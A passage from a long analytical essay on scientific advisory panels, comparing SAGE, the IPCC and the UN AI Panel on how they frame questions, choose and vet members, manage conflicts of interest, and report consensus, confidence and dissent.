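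SAGE's formal role was closest to that of a science arbiter, since its advice was "limited to scientific matters". An arbiter needs good questions, and Hallett found that SAGE and its sub-groups often did not get them. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, said officials asked questions that were "too granular" for the available evidence. SPI-M-O, the modelling sub-group, received more requests for specific scenarios than it could handle. By contrast, James Rubin, who chaired the behavioural science sub-group, described some early requests as "unclear or vague". Advisers often had to clarify or rewrite a question before they could start on it, which delayed the advice.

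Departments also sent requests directly to the sub-groups instead of through the proper channel. Catherine Noakes, who chaired the environmental modelling sub-group, recalled "almost impossible timescales". Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, thought scientists and policymakers should have run a central clearing house from early on to sort and prioritise the requests.

Advisers also did not always know what the government was trying to achieve. Ministers had not clearly stated their objectives or their "red lines", the measures they would refuse to consider. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist who worked with SPI-M-O, said the group was slow to model lockdowns in detail and should have spent more time on them in early March 2020. He explained, "It was not clear to me that such radical measures were politically acceptable."

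Ministers should answer for not stating their objectives, but the modellers could have modelled a lockdown without a request, since SPI-M-O's participants had started much of its research themselves. They held back partly because of a guess about politics, the kind of judgment that the separation of science from policy is supposed to leave to ministers. A line in the commission asking for "all measures that could substantially reduce infections, whether or not they seem politically acceptable" might have prevented this.

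The Welsh Government had a similar problem. Robert Hoyle, its head of science, asked at his first advisory meeting what the strategy was. He was told it was essentially to reduce harm, and he was never convinced that the strategy became any clearer. In Northern Ireland, the Executive Committee, the devolved government's cabinet, could not directly commission advice from the scientific group there and did not try to.

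Andrew Morris, who chaired Scotland's advisory group, estimated that the government had commissioned about 80% of the group's advice. The group also gave unrequested advice on eight occasions, on topics from testing to risk communication. Morris considered this freedom a strength of an independent group. A group that can raise a subject itself is also partly responsible for staying silent about it, even if nobody asked.

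The UK government improved its process in the summer of 2020, when officials began to sort and track requests. From December, the head of the Cabinet Office's COVID-19 taskforce attended SAGE meetings, and this helped the scientists understand which policies were conceivable. For any future pandemic, Hallett recommended clear channels, screened questions and a better explanation of governments' aims from the start.

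Written commissions also help a forum afterwards, because without a record of the question, an inquiry can't easily tell whether an adviser missed something or the government never asked about it. Public Health Wales has no comprehensive record of all the advice it gave early in the pandemic, and the Welsh Government did not adopt a more systematic way of requesting advice until October 2020.

### A menu of options

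Hallett suggested that in future emergencies advisers give decision-makers a menu of options, with advice on each, and leave the choice to ministers. This is close to Pielke's idea of the "honest broker". Ottmar Edenhofer and Martin Kowarsch proposed something similar for climate assessment, where scientists would act as "map-makers" who show different routes to a goal and the side effects of each.

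The obvious objection is that a panel that lists policy options also chooses which ones to include. Mahony discusses bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, in which plants are burned for energy and the carbon dioxide is buried. Many of the low-emission scenarios in the IPCC's fifth assessment relied heavily on it, though it was largely unproven. The IPCC did not tell governments to adopt it, but it has increasingly appeared in national plans since 2015. Silke Beck and Jeroen Oomen argued that the IPCC had acted as a "corridor-maker" as well as a map-maker, because its scenarios narrowed people's ideas of which routes were possible.

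A decision about releasing an AI model shows both the value of a menu and this weakness. Suppose a regulator asks a panel what evidence would justify delaying a model's release by three months. The panel estimates the chance that someone will use the model in a major cyberattack within a year, and how much users would lose by waiting. The figures below are invented, and the last column assumes an attack would cause $3 billion in harm.

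| Option | Chance of attack | Cost of waiting | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 4% | None | $120 million |
| Release to vetted users first | 3% | $10 million | $100 million |
| Delay for three months of testing | 2% | $50 million | $110 million |

Releasing the model to vetted users first is the cheapest option. But if the panel had omitted it, delay would have looked best, and the regulator would have had no sign that an option was missing. To reduce this risk, the regulator could ask the panel to list the options it rejected, and let outsiders propose others before the panel finishes.

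The panel can report that immediate release is cheapest if the harm from an attack would be below $1 billion, vetted release if it would be between $1 billion and $4 billion, and delay if it would be higher. It does not have to decide how bad an attack would be. This is nearly as definite as a recommendation, but the regulator has to supply the value judgment and can be asked to defend it. A regulator who chose immediate release could not claim that the panel had been unclear.

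Real estimates would be rougher. If testing might reduce the chance of an attack by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points, an attack would have to cause somewhere between $2 billion and $10 billion of harm to justify delaying release. A regulator who expected $3 billion of harm would not get a clear answer. The panel would also need data from the company. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI noted that government experts mostly receive the test results that developers choose to share. It also noted that developers set their own risk thresholds for restricting a model, and no outsider verifies them. If a panel avoids discussing thresholds to stay neutral, the company's threshold remains in place by default.

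Governments already make decisions of this kind. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce compelled the AI company Anthropic to disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. The suspension lasted 18 days, and Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticised the government for imposing and reversing it at its own discretion rather than through a process set out in law. A published menu would have given Congress something to compare the decision with, though it would not have supplied the legal process.

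### How the UN AI Panel chose its topics

Governments negotiated the UN AI Panel's mandate in 2025, and the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists at least five readings of the draft resolution. The mandate covers the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of non-military AI, which is so broad that the panel could choose most of its topics. Before the first report, the United Nations gave examples of what the panel might cover, such as safe AI systems, open-source software and human rights. These examples closely match the resolution's agenda for the Global Dialogue, but the panel did not have to follow them.

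The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in its preliminary report of July 2026 that it would focus on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks. It made general-purpose AI the main topic and noted that companies and others were deploying these systems at scale. The executive summary does not explain how the panel decided which issues were the most pressing.

Tucker and colleagues objected a week later that the report put frontier AI (the most advanced systems) and catastrophic risk first, and covered the harms and inequalities of existing systems in much less depth. They noted that this emphasis matched the research interests of some prominent members. They did not question those members' integrity, but argued that readers could not tell whether the ranking reflected the importance of the topics or the make-up of the panel. Dignum, one of the critics, had served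 on the earlier UN body that recommended creating such a panel, and so was not opposed to the idea itself.

Their complaint about the ranking seems overstated. The executive summary discusses AI-generated child abuse material and deaths linked to chatbots before it turns to catastrophic risks, and three of the report's eight headline findings concern the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries or the gap between them and everyone else. The complaint about method is stronger. When a panel has full discretion over its content, only the panel can explain its choices, and a reader who thinks the balance is about right still cannot check how the panel reached it.

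The same question came up with the first thematic brief. In July, the panel had named as possible subjects the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and AI in courts, finance and other sectors. In September, it published a brief on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident instead. It was free to do so because the list was open-ended and the panel had promised to address issues as they arose. But in October, Tucker and colleagues asked why the panel had picked this incident first and why it had treated it as a problem of AI agents.

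The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not appear to have replied publicly to either criticism. Its press release for the brief, issued before the October article, contains a partial answer. In it, Bengio said that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together in "a real system, not a laboratory". This is a good reason to study the incident, but it doesn't explain why the incident should come before child safety, where the panel had already reported serious harm.

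A page with each brief explaining why the panel chose that topic would help a lot. The panel could list the other topics it considered, how it compared their severity and the number of people affected, and whether any government had a decision pending. Governments could also request briefs, since the panel has offered to take on new tasks that member states set. A government that asked for a brief on child safety and didn't receive one could fairly demand an explanation. Governments that never asked would share responsibility for the missing brief.

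## Who chooses, pays and vets the members

Some critics of the UN AI Panel suspected that its choice of topics reflected who was on it. The panel cannot fully answer them because it did not pick its own members. Whoever did should be able to explain why they chose these people, who pays for the members' work and what the members could gain from the panel's findings.

### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

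The founding resolution required the Secretary-General to publish selection criteria and hold an open call. According to the United Nations, the call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and attracted more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* lists the post as unpaid.

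Three UN bodies then reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the education and science agency UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres called this review independent in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The same three bodies now provide the panel's secretariat, so they helped select the members they work for.

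On 4 February 2026, Guterres recommended 40 people from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States had two each, according to a list from IISD, a sustainable development think tank. The final resolution allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation. A draft that the UN General Assembly discussed in June 2025 limited only nationality. The affiliation limit prevents one company from filling the panel with its employees, but it does not limit how many members work for companies overall.

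About 1.5% of applicants succeeded. The criteria were expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of gender, geography and levels of development. Thousands of panels could have met these criteria. Guterres is the obvious person to answer for the choice, since the list was his, but the Assembly has little to question him about if it has only the criteria. It would help to have a sentence on each member explaining which gap in expertise that person fills.

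### The vote

The General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members on 12 February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The remaining 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

The United States, which had requested the vote, objected to the panel itself, not to particular members. Its representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* quotes the US diplomat Lauren Lovelace saying AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Neither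 the panel nor the Dialogue can regulate anything, so the US objection probably reflects concern about where their work might lead.

Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert whom Russia had nominated. Its representative said this person had close links to Russian institutions, including "managing a leading State-owned bank", and might have a conflict of interest. The only Russian on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page is Andrei Neznamov, whose biography lists him as managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank. That is a senior job, but he doesn't run the bank. He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

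The UN's account of the meeting gives no reasons for the votes of Paraguay and Tunisia.

Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not oppose one candidate without withholding support from the other 39. Separate votes on each candidate would have solved this problem, but they would have let governments block scientists for political reasons, which would have been worse. Written objections might work better. A government would have to state the conflict of interest it alleged, and the Secretary-General would have to reply before the vote.

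Governments had already argued about their own role in choosing the experts. According to CFR, developing countries wanted more involvement in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Under the compromise, governments could nominate candidates but had no guaranteed seats. The G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), delivered for the developing countries on the day of the vote, welcomed Guterres's list.

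### Members with ties to companies

Governments agreed more readily that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. Yet CFR counted four members whose primary jobs are at big US technology firms. They appear to be Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya; Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta; and Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce. None of them is listed as American, so the nationality cap did not limit how many seats employees of US companies held.

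Other members have commercial ties too. Román Orús co-founded the company Multiverse Computing, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, although he now directs a research laboratory.

The panel's four company employees cannot outvote its other 36 members, but they could be a majority in one of the seven groups that draft its work if they all joined the same one. The groups would average fewer than six members if everyone joined only one. Bengio told the General Assembly in June 2026 that members had ranked and chosen their own groups, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). He added that every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, which makes it harder for a group to include something without other members noticing. Even so, readers would learn more from a list of who drafted each part than from a list of all 40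 members.

At the same meeting, the *EU Statement* (2026) asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest, given how many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. It also asked for safeguards to keep those organisations out of the panel's internal discussions. Ressa replied that members had to keep their disclosures up to date, and that the panel had confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who could attend meetings or see documents. She said members discussed concerns about undue influence openly among themselves.

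The Assembly could not properly judge this explanation because it had no published declarations to check it against. Ressa's list of safeguards also left out recusal, the practice of members staying out of discussions that affect their own interests.

The resolution requires "full disclosure" of conflicts of interest, but it does not require members to disclose them publicly or set a procedure for handling disclosed conflicts. CFR points out that the panel's own leaders have to write those rules, whereas member governments decide on them at the IPCC. In February, the UK urged the new members to publish their procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion.

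Tucker and colleagues noted that, by July 2026, the panel had still not published individual declarations. They said the public therefore had to take the panel's independence on trust, though the lack of published declarations was not evidence that companies or donors had captured it.

In September, the dispute moved from missing documents to specific relationships. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation for the British news outlet Byline Times, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, AI companies the panel had assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Before the investigation, the UN had said publicly that mandatory disclosure and service in a personal capacity help keep the panel impartial. It does not appear to have announced a change of policy since.

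It damages a panel when readers learn about its members' interests from a journalist instead of the panel, even though a conflict of interest does not show that anyone changed a finding. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for expert panels that science academies convene, warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report however competent its authors are. Publishing the declarations in February would have caused the UN little trouble and let it say it had hidden nothing.

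### Who pays

Panel members give a lot of unpaid time. Bengio said that most of them attended two or three meetings a week while preparing the preliminary report. Their employers often bear the cost. A large company can easily lend a researcher for a few hours a week, while a lecturer with a heavy teaching load may have to do the work at night. Not paying members therefore probably favours candidates with rich employers, even though it might seem to protect members' independence. The UN could offer an allowance to members whose institutions cannot give them time off.

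The panel's other costs fall partly on the UN, which has to support it from existing resources. The UN General Assembly also invited governments, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute, provided that their contributions were made public. Tucker and colleagues found four funders named in the preliminary report: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which they describe as "rooted in technology-sector wealth". The report did not give amounts or conditions, or separate money from help in kind, such as a venue.

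A list of donors' names does not show how much a panel depends on each one. A panel can lose a donor that covers 5% of its budget without much harm, but losing one that covers 60% could stop it from meeting.

Treating every grant as a sign of control would be unfair. Tech Policy Press had received money from the Omidyar Network, but it still published the complaint by Tucker and colleagues about another body that the network funds. It disclosed its own grant beneath the complaint.

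Dependence on governments is at least as hard to avoid. Spain helped to negotiate the founding resolution, is one of the panel's funders and offered to host its first in-person meeting, which took place in Madrid in April. When governments met at the General Assembly to question Bengio, he told them that the Madrid meeting had been "an unequivocal success" and asked them to fund more like it.

Tucker and colleagues want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government funds a particular output. Pooling would make it harder for a donor to buy influence over one brief, but a large donor could still threaten to leave. That threat would be weaker if donors committed their money for the members' full three-year term.

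### How other bodies handle interests

Tucker and colleagues compared three ways of disclosing experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, publishes its experts' individual declarations in searchable databases. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. IPCC scientists disclose their interests in confidence to a standing committee. Tucker and colleagues recommended that the UN AI Panel publish itemised declarations, as the European Medicines Agency does.

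The EU's scientific panel on AI has a similar rule. In *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), a response to the draft rules, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, points out that the AI Act itself requires public declarations. It proposed publishing them within two weeks and including relevant interests of close family members. The Act also requires the panel's experts to be independent of companies that provide AI systems or general-purpose models, so the four company employees on the UN AI Panel would probably not qualify.

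Confidential review may make people more candid about their family finances, because only a small committee will read about them, but outsiders then have to trust the committee. A panel could publish each member's employer, funders and significant shareholdings, and show exact sums and family details only to the committee. It could then publish the committee's decisions, including who had to stay out of which discussion.

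A committee that reviews conflicts of interest needs a definition of them. The IPCC (2024) distinguishes them from bias. Someone has a conflict if they could make "a direct and material gain" from a report's conclusions, and a bias if they only hold a strong view. The IPCC deals with bias by choosing authors whose views balance one another. Its conflict-of-interest policy covers current interests but not past ones that can no longer affect behaviour. Under that rule, Wang's former role at Alibaba Cloud would matter only if he still stood to gain from it, for example through shares.

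The UN's definition is broader, because it includes professional and personal interests. Bengio, for instance, is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, and a report that stresses the dangers of AI could help it raise money. He was warning about those dangers before he founded it, so the job did not create his view, but readers should still know about this professional interest. The complaint that the panel's priorities match some members' research interests is mostly about bias, which a declaration form would not fix. A panel can only deal with that bias by including people who disagree.

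Conflicts can also bias members in opposite directions. The panel's brief on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident concerned OpenAI, in which Microsoft is a major investor and with which Google and Meta compete. A Microsoft employee might gain from a gentle brief, and a Google or Meta employee from a harsh one. A rule that only kept members out of discussions of their own employer would have missed these conflicts. A useful recusal rule would also need to cover the employer's rivals and investments.

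The United States regulates the committee as a whole. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, committees that advise the federal government must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view they represent. They must generally meet in public and let people inspect their papers. US practice also distinguishes members who represent an interest, such as an industry, from members who are supposed to give independent judgment. Readers then know how to treat an industry representative's views, which is more honest than pretending that everyone is neutral. All members of the UN AI Panel serve in a personal capacity, including those employed by AI companies.

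### National panels

SAGE found many of its experts through existing scientific networks rather than an open call like the UN's. Recruiting through networks is faster, and SAGE sometimes had to advise within days, whereas the UN needed 20 weeks to get from its open call to the appointments. But recruiters who rely on people they already know will miss good scientists they have never met, and nobody has to explain why those scientists were left out. The UK's COVID-19 inquiry later proposed a register of experts for future emergencies, which would let a government advertise and check for conflicts of interest in advance, then assemble a group overnight. The register would work only if officials kept it up to date and chose people from it.

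The US Department of Homeland Security took almost the opposite approach to industry from the EU. In April 2024, it set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The board included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, along with academics, civil rights leaders and public officials. That November, the department published a voluntary framework it had drawn up with the board. The framework set out responsibilities for AI developers and others, including the executives' own companies.

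Chief executives should reply to the board's advice rather than write it. Unlike professors, they can order their companies to change, which is useful but makes them decision-makers.

The board did not last long enough to show whether the arrangement could work. In January 2025, the new administration ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees. That June, the US health secretary dismissed the government's vaccine advisers. A minister who can remove a whole panel at once can strongly influence what the next one dares to write. No single government can do this to the UN AI Panel, whose members serve fixed terms until February 2029.

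Yutaka Matsuo chairs Japan's Expert Committee on Artificial Intelligence Strategy, a national panel under the Cabinet Office, and is also a member of the UN AI Panel. Holding both roles may be useful, since he knows what questions a government needs answered. It could become awkward if the UN panel writes its proposed brief on how well AI governance instruments work, because he might then have to assess policies he had advised on. Japan also helps to fund the UN panel. A declaration of interests that covered only companies would not reveal his government role or Japan's funding.

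### Should employees of AI companies be members?

The best argument for including company employees is that they understand the newest systems. Much of what companies know about training and testing these systems never appears in academic papers, and a panel without that knowledge could misread a benchmark or accept a company's safety claims without question. An engineer who has run such tests is more likely to notice what a company has left out.

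How much a panel gains from a company employee depends on the employee's job. Nickel's research at Meta concerns the alignment and governance of the most advanced AI, while Tadesse's lab at Microsoft works with governments, non-profits and academics on applications for global challenges. Both people's expertise is useful to the UN AI Panel, but only Nickel's closely fits the argument about frontier systems. No member's biography lists a post at OpenAI or Anthropic. The panel has therefore accepted some of the conflicts of interest that come with company employees without gaining inside knowledge of two of the leading developers.

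Employees' contracts also normally forbid them to reveal unpublished test results, even if they sit on a UN panel. They can mostly contribute judgment, such as whether a claimed safeguard is likely to work. But they may use the same judgment to make their employer's practices seem normal. They can do this without being dishonest, because people who have spent years inside a company tend to find its habits reasonable.

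Excluding company employees would not make a panel free of industry influence. As CFR notes, companies fund much of AI research, so many professors depend on their grants, and a professor who wants another grant may be as reluctant to offend a company as an employee would be. A ban on employees would remove the most visible ties and could give the false impression that the remaining members had none.

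Some proposals would draw on industry's knowledge while limiting its influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested separate advisory councils for industry and civil society. It would also have allowed up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. The industry council is the better idea, because three such experts would make up half of a group of six.

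Companies have other ways to be heard at the UN. In July 2026, Common Dreams, citing Axios, reported that the UN and the ITU were convening an AI for Good Global Commission. Its co-chairs were Rwandan president Paul Kagame and Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff, and its members included the head of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic. The commission is separate from the scientific panel, but it weakens the argument that companies need seats on the panel to be heard.

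On balance, a panel that assesses AI companies should treat their employees as expert witnesses, not authors. Employees could answer questions, correct technical errors and comment on drafts, and the panel could publish their comments with its replies. The resolution already allows the panel to consult outside experts informally. The panel would keep most of the benefit of having employees as members, because a witness can explain how a test works as well as a member can. It would lose some candour, since people speak more freely in a closed meeting than in published comments.

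Until its current members' terms end, the UN AI Panel could publish their interests, bar company employees from drafting passages about their employers or those employers' rivals, and name the people who drafted each chapter. The General Assembly would then know whom to ask if a chapter was too favorable to a company.

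## How a panel reports consensus, confidence and dissent

Even if the UN AI Panel named who drafted each chapter, readers would not know how much the drafters agreed. Most panels publish a single text, and combining many opinions into one always loses some information. If the text turns out to be wrong, a forum needs to know who believed it.

### Forty opinions in one text

Suppose a panel of 40 estimates the chance that AI will cause a particular disaster within ten years. Twenty members put the risk at 1% and twenty at 30%. The average is 15.5%, which no member believes. A minister who reads only that figure will probably think the members roughly agree.

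Other ways of combining the estimates can give different answers. Some forecasters convert the probabilities into odds and take their geometric mean, which here gives about 6%. The median is also 15.5%, but it would fall to 1% if a single member moved from 30% to 1%. If the government has decided to act on any risk above 10%, the panel's choice of method determines whether the government acts, and few people outside the secretariat would notice.

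A minister who has to decide today, and has no idea which camp is right, could reasonably use the average of 15.5%. The average is less adequate when there is time to learn more. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and would prevent a disaster costing $1 billion. At 15.5%, going without the safeguard costs $155 million on average, so the minister should buy it. But if a study could establish which camp was right, half the time it would show that the risk was 1%, and the minister could skip the safeguard and accept an average loss of $10 million. The average cost would fall from $100 million to $55 million, so the study would be worth up to $45 million. If all 40 members had said 15.5%, there would be no dispute for the study to settle. The minister can't tell from the average alone whether the panel is split or agreed.

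Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that when mathematical models of AI risk built on different assumptions disagree, the disagreement helps to show which assumptions matter most. They also see a role for averaging the models' results, which has worked well in weather forecasting. But weather forecasters can check their predictions within days and give more weight to the most accurate models, while there is no record of AI catastrophes to check against.

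Jackson and colleagues point out that models that give different estimates of a risk may still rank the safeguards in the same order. Similarly, the 40 members might differ on the size of the risk but all think that testing a system before release would reduce it more than labelling its output would. The panel could report that agreement separately, and a minister may find it more useful than any single estimate of the risk.

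Panels often negotiate wording instead of averaging their members' estimates. All 40 members could probably agree to call the risk "low but significant". That phrase is worse than the average of 15.5%, because readers cannot work out either estimate from it.

### SAGE's consensus minutes

SAGE wrote its minutes as consensus statements because of a July 2010 review of the UK's response to swine flu. In it, Dame Deirdre Hine recommended that governments receive "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". During COVID-19, the co-chairs, Vallance and Whitty, signed off the minutes. Hallett found that the minutes did not capture the full discussion and left out minority opinions, which could have been significant.

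Angela McLean, who succeeded Vallance as chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that a SAGE consensus position was different from a compromise. Whitty described it as a central view of the science, with an indication of the spread of opinion "where necessary". Reporting a central view works if most opinions are near the middle, but in the example of 1% and 30%, none are.

SAGE only occasionally graded its findings by confidence. Whitty said that it should have had the discipline of "saying high confidence and low confidence" from the beginning.

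Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who took part in SAGE's modelling sub-group, SPI-M-O, thought that SAGE put too much emphasis on consensus and too little on minority views. He worried mainly that ministers who see a single view have "an overly limited set of options" and that their decisions will tend to follow one route. He added that reporting what was really the majority view might have given an impression of groupthink.

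Groupthink, a term popularised by the psychologist Irving Janis, is the tendency of close-knit groups to suppress doubts to preserve agreement. Leaving dissent out of the minutes is a different fault and easier to fix, because the secretariat only has to record doubts that members have already voiced. SAGE and its sister groups may have had some of both. Leon Danon, another SPI-M-O participant, said that modellers from two London institutions dominated the sub-group and that its advice was less robust as a result. In Wales, some advisers thought that a lack of diversity had contributed to too little challenge.

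One remedy for groupthink is to collect each member's estimate privately before the discussion. In the Delphi method, experts give private estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. Private estimates would also have given SAGE a record of the spread of opinion with little extra work.

Whitty accepted that leaving out minority views was a "potential weakness", but said ministers could learn about them in two other ways. He and Vallance regularly briefed the Prime Minister and tried to convey the range of opinion, and officials from government departments sat in on SAGE meetings and heard the debate. Hallett noted that the briefings helped only people who attended them or could get a summary. She also found it unclear whether the officials generally felt able to challenge the minutes. Spoken briefings also make accountability harder, because an inquiry may be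 unable to establish what a minister heard.

Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, gave a more fundamental defence of consensus. He argued that a prime minister presented with a range of opinions would ask which one to listen to. The government would then rely on one person's view instead of a position that many experts had discussed and tested.

Van-Tam was probably right about how busy politicians behave, but Boris Johnson still looked for other opinions despite receiving consensus minutes. On 20 September 2020, he met "dissenting scientists" and Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. He was reasonable to seek a challenge to his usual advice, but he could not learn from SAGE's minutes whether any of its participants shared the dissenters' doubts, or how the majority had answered them.

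Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, estimated that reaching consensus also delayed advice by two calendar days at most. Infections that double every three days grow by almost 60% in two days, so the delay was not trivial. Hallett still considered the delay worthwhile because the result was a unified view from several disciplines.

She concluded that the consensus approach worked on balance, because it strengthened the advice and spared ministers from choosing between competing experts. She thought it would have been unrealistic to record every variant of opinion in a fast-moving crisis. For future emergencies, she wanted the minutes to state the group's level of confidence, highlight uncertainties more clearly and explain their causes.

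These changes would help, but a confidence grade cannot replace a minority view. "Medium confidence" could mean that everyone is moderately sure, or that half the group is certain and the other half thinks the finding is wrong. The Scottish and Welsh advisory groups partly solved this by aiming for agreement and reporting in their advice when they could not reach it.

Decision-makers also need to read the record of dissent. Arlene Foster, then Northern Ireland's First Minister, told the inquiry that elected decision-makers should be entitled to understand "the basis for dissenting views". Hallett agreed that politicians should examine the material behind a consensus, but found no evidence that Northern Ireland's politicians had asked for papers from SAGE or from their own scientific group.

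### The IPCC's confidence language

The IPCC uses confidence language much more systematically than SAGE did. When its authors can estimate how probable a finding is, they choose from a fixed list of terms. These are the main ones:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
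| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A separate scale, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, combines the strength of the evidence with the level of agreement among experts. Authors can also report the two individually, for example as "limited evidence, high agreement". This lets readers distinguish a question that few people have studied from one that many have studied and still dispute.

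IPCC authors reach consensus through discussion rather than voting. According to Bommasani, the standard terms let them express uncertainty without forcing artificial agreement, and a report can describe alternative interpretations. The IPCC's governing principles also provide for including differing scientific views in the report where appropriate.

Fixed terms make it easier to hold a panel to account for the quality of its advice. Judging advisers by a single outcome is unfair, because an event with a 10% chance will sometimes happen. But suppose a panel calls 20 separate findings "very likely" and five turn out to be wrong. If each had a 90% chance of being right, five or more would be wrong only about 4% of the time, so a forum would have good reason to ask whether the panel had been overconfident. Many of the IPCC's projections run to 2100, so testing them this way could take decades.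 An AI panel that made claims about the next 12 months could build a track record within a few years.

The bands overlap, though, so an author who is 97% sure can call something "likely" without being wrong. They are also too broad for rare disasters. A risk of 1% and a risk of 30% both count as "unlikely", so all 40 members of the divided panel could agree on that word while their estimates differed by a factor of 30. For catastrophic risks, a panel should give numbers as well as terms.

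Readers may not interpret a panel's probability terms as intended. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked people what probabilities they thought sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. Their answers were generally closer to 50% than the official definitions, even when they could look the definitions up. Printing the numbers beside the words brought answers closer to the official definitions.

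### The missing ice sheets

Confidence language cannot make up for what an estimate leaves out. In 2007, the IPCC projected that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s. This range excluded rapid changes in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica because the IPCC's authors did not think the published research could support an estimate of them.

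They stated the omission beside the figures, added that faster ice flow could raise the upper end by 10 to 20 centimetres if it increased in line with temperature, and said they could not rule out more. But a range is much easier to remember than its conditions, and a coastal engineer who saw only the headline numbers might have planned for 59 centimetres. The danger also appeared to have shrunk, since the top of the range in the previous assessment, from 2001, had been 88 centimetres. The upper figure fell partly because the two reports treated uncertainty differently. In 2013, the IPCC included changes in ice flow and gave a range of 26 to 82 centimetres.

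*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007), which used the ice sheets as an example, accepted that consensus had helped persuade governments that humans were changing the climate. It argued that governments, once persuaded, needed a full exploration of the uncertainty more than another demonstration of agreement. A group looking for common ground tends to settle on what its models can calculate and say little about processes it understands poorly, which may be the most dangerous ones. The paper recommended that the IPCC publish the range of views among its authors, emphasizing where they had disagreed.

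In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued that this caution was widespread. They reviewed earlier predictions and concluded that scientists had been more likely to underestimate the effects of climate change than to exaggerate them. They called this "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it to scientific norms such as restraint and scepticism. A scientist who makes a dramatic claim risks looking unprofessional, even if the evidence supports it.

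Michael Oppenheimer worked on both papers, so they are not fully independent, and Brysse and her colleagues relied on a limited set of cases. There are also counterexamples, such as the IPCC's incorrect statement in the same 2007 assessment that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. It therefore makes more sense to ask a panel what its estimate excludes, and to ask the members who know most about the excluded part for their own estimates, than to assume that every consensus is too mild and adjust it upwards.

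An AI panel could easily repeat the mistake with the ice sheets. Researchers can measure how often a model helps a novice with a laboratory task, but they have much less evidence on how thousands of interacting AI agents would behave. If a panel gives a precise figure for the laboratory task and a vague sentence about the agents, many readers will remember only the laboratory task. Jackson and colleagues warn that current AI risk models may be lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen.

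### How AI panels handle disagreement

The UK government set a procedure for handling dissent in the first International AI Safety Report. The Chair and secretariat had to seek consensus among the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, whom governments and the UN had nominated. If they failed, the Chair decided. Panel members then saw a near-final version, and any who still disagreed could have their views noted in footnotes or an appendix. This procedure is good because one identifiable person settles the text, and dissenters can put their objections on the record without holding it up.

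The procedure gave this right only to the nominees, who advised on the text, and did not mention the scientists who wrote it. The writers were to "assume shared credit" for the report but had no formal way to publish their disagreement with the Chair's final wording.

The procedure applied to both publications of the first report, the interim edition of May 2024 and the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The interim edition, published by DSIT, has a one-page section headed "Differing views" between the Chair's note and the glossary. The contributors also admitted in the executive summary that they continued to disagree on "several questions, minor and major". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list no such section in the contents of the second full report. They explain that the writers and Chair considered reviewers' feedback and included it "where appropriate", but their description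 of the process does not mention a right to have a differing view printed.

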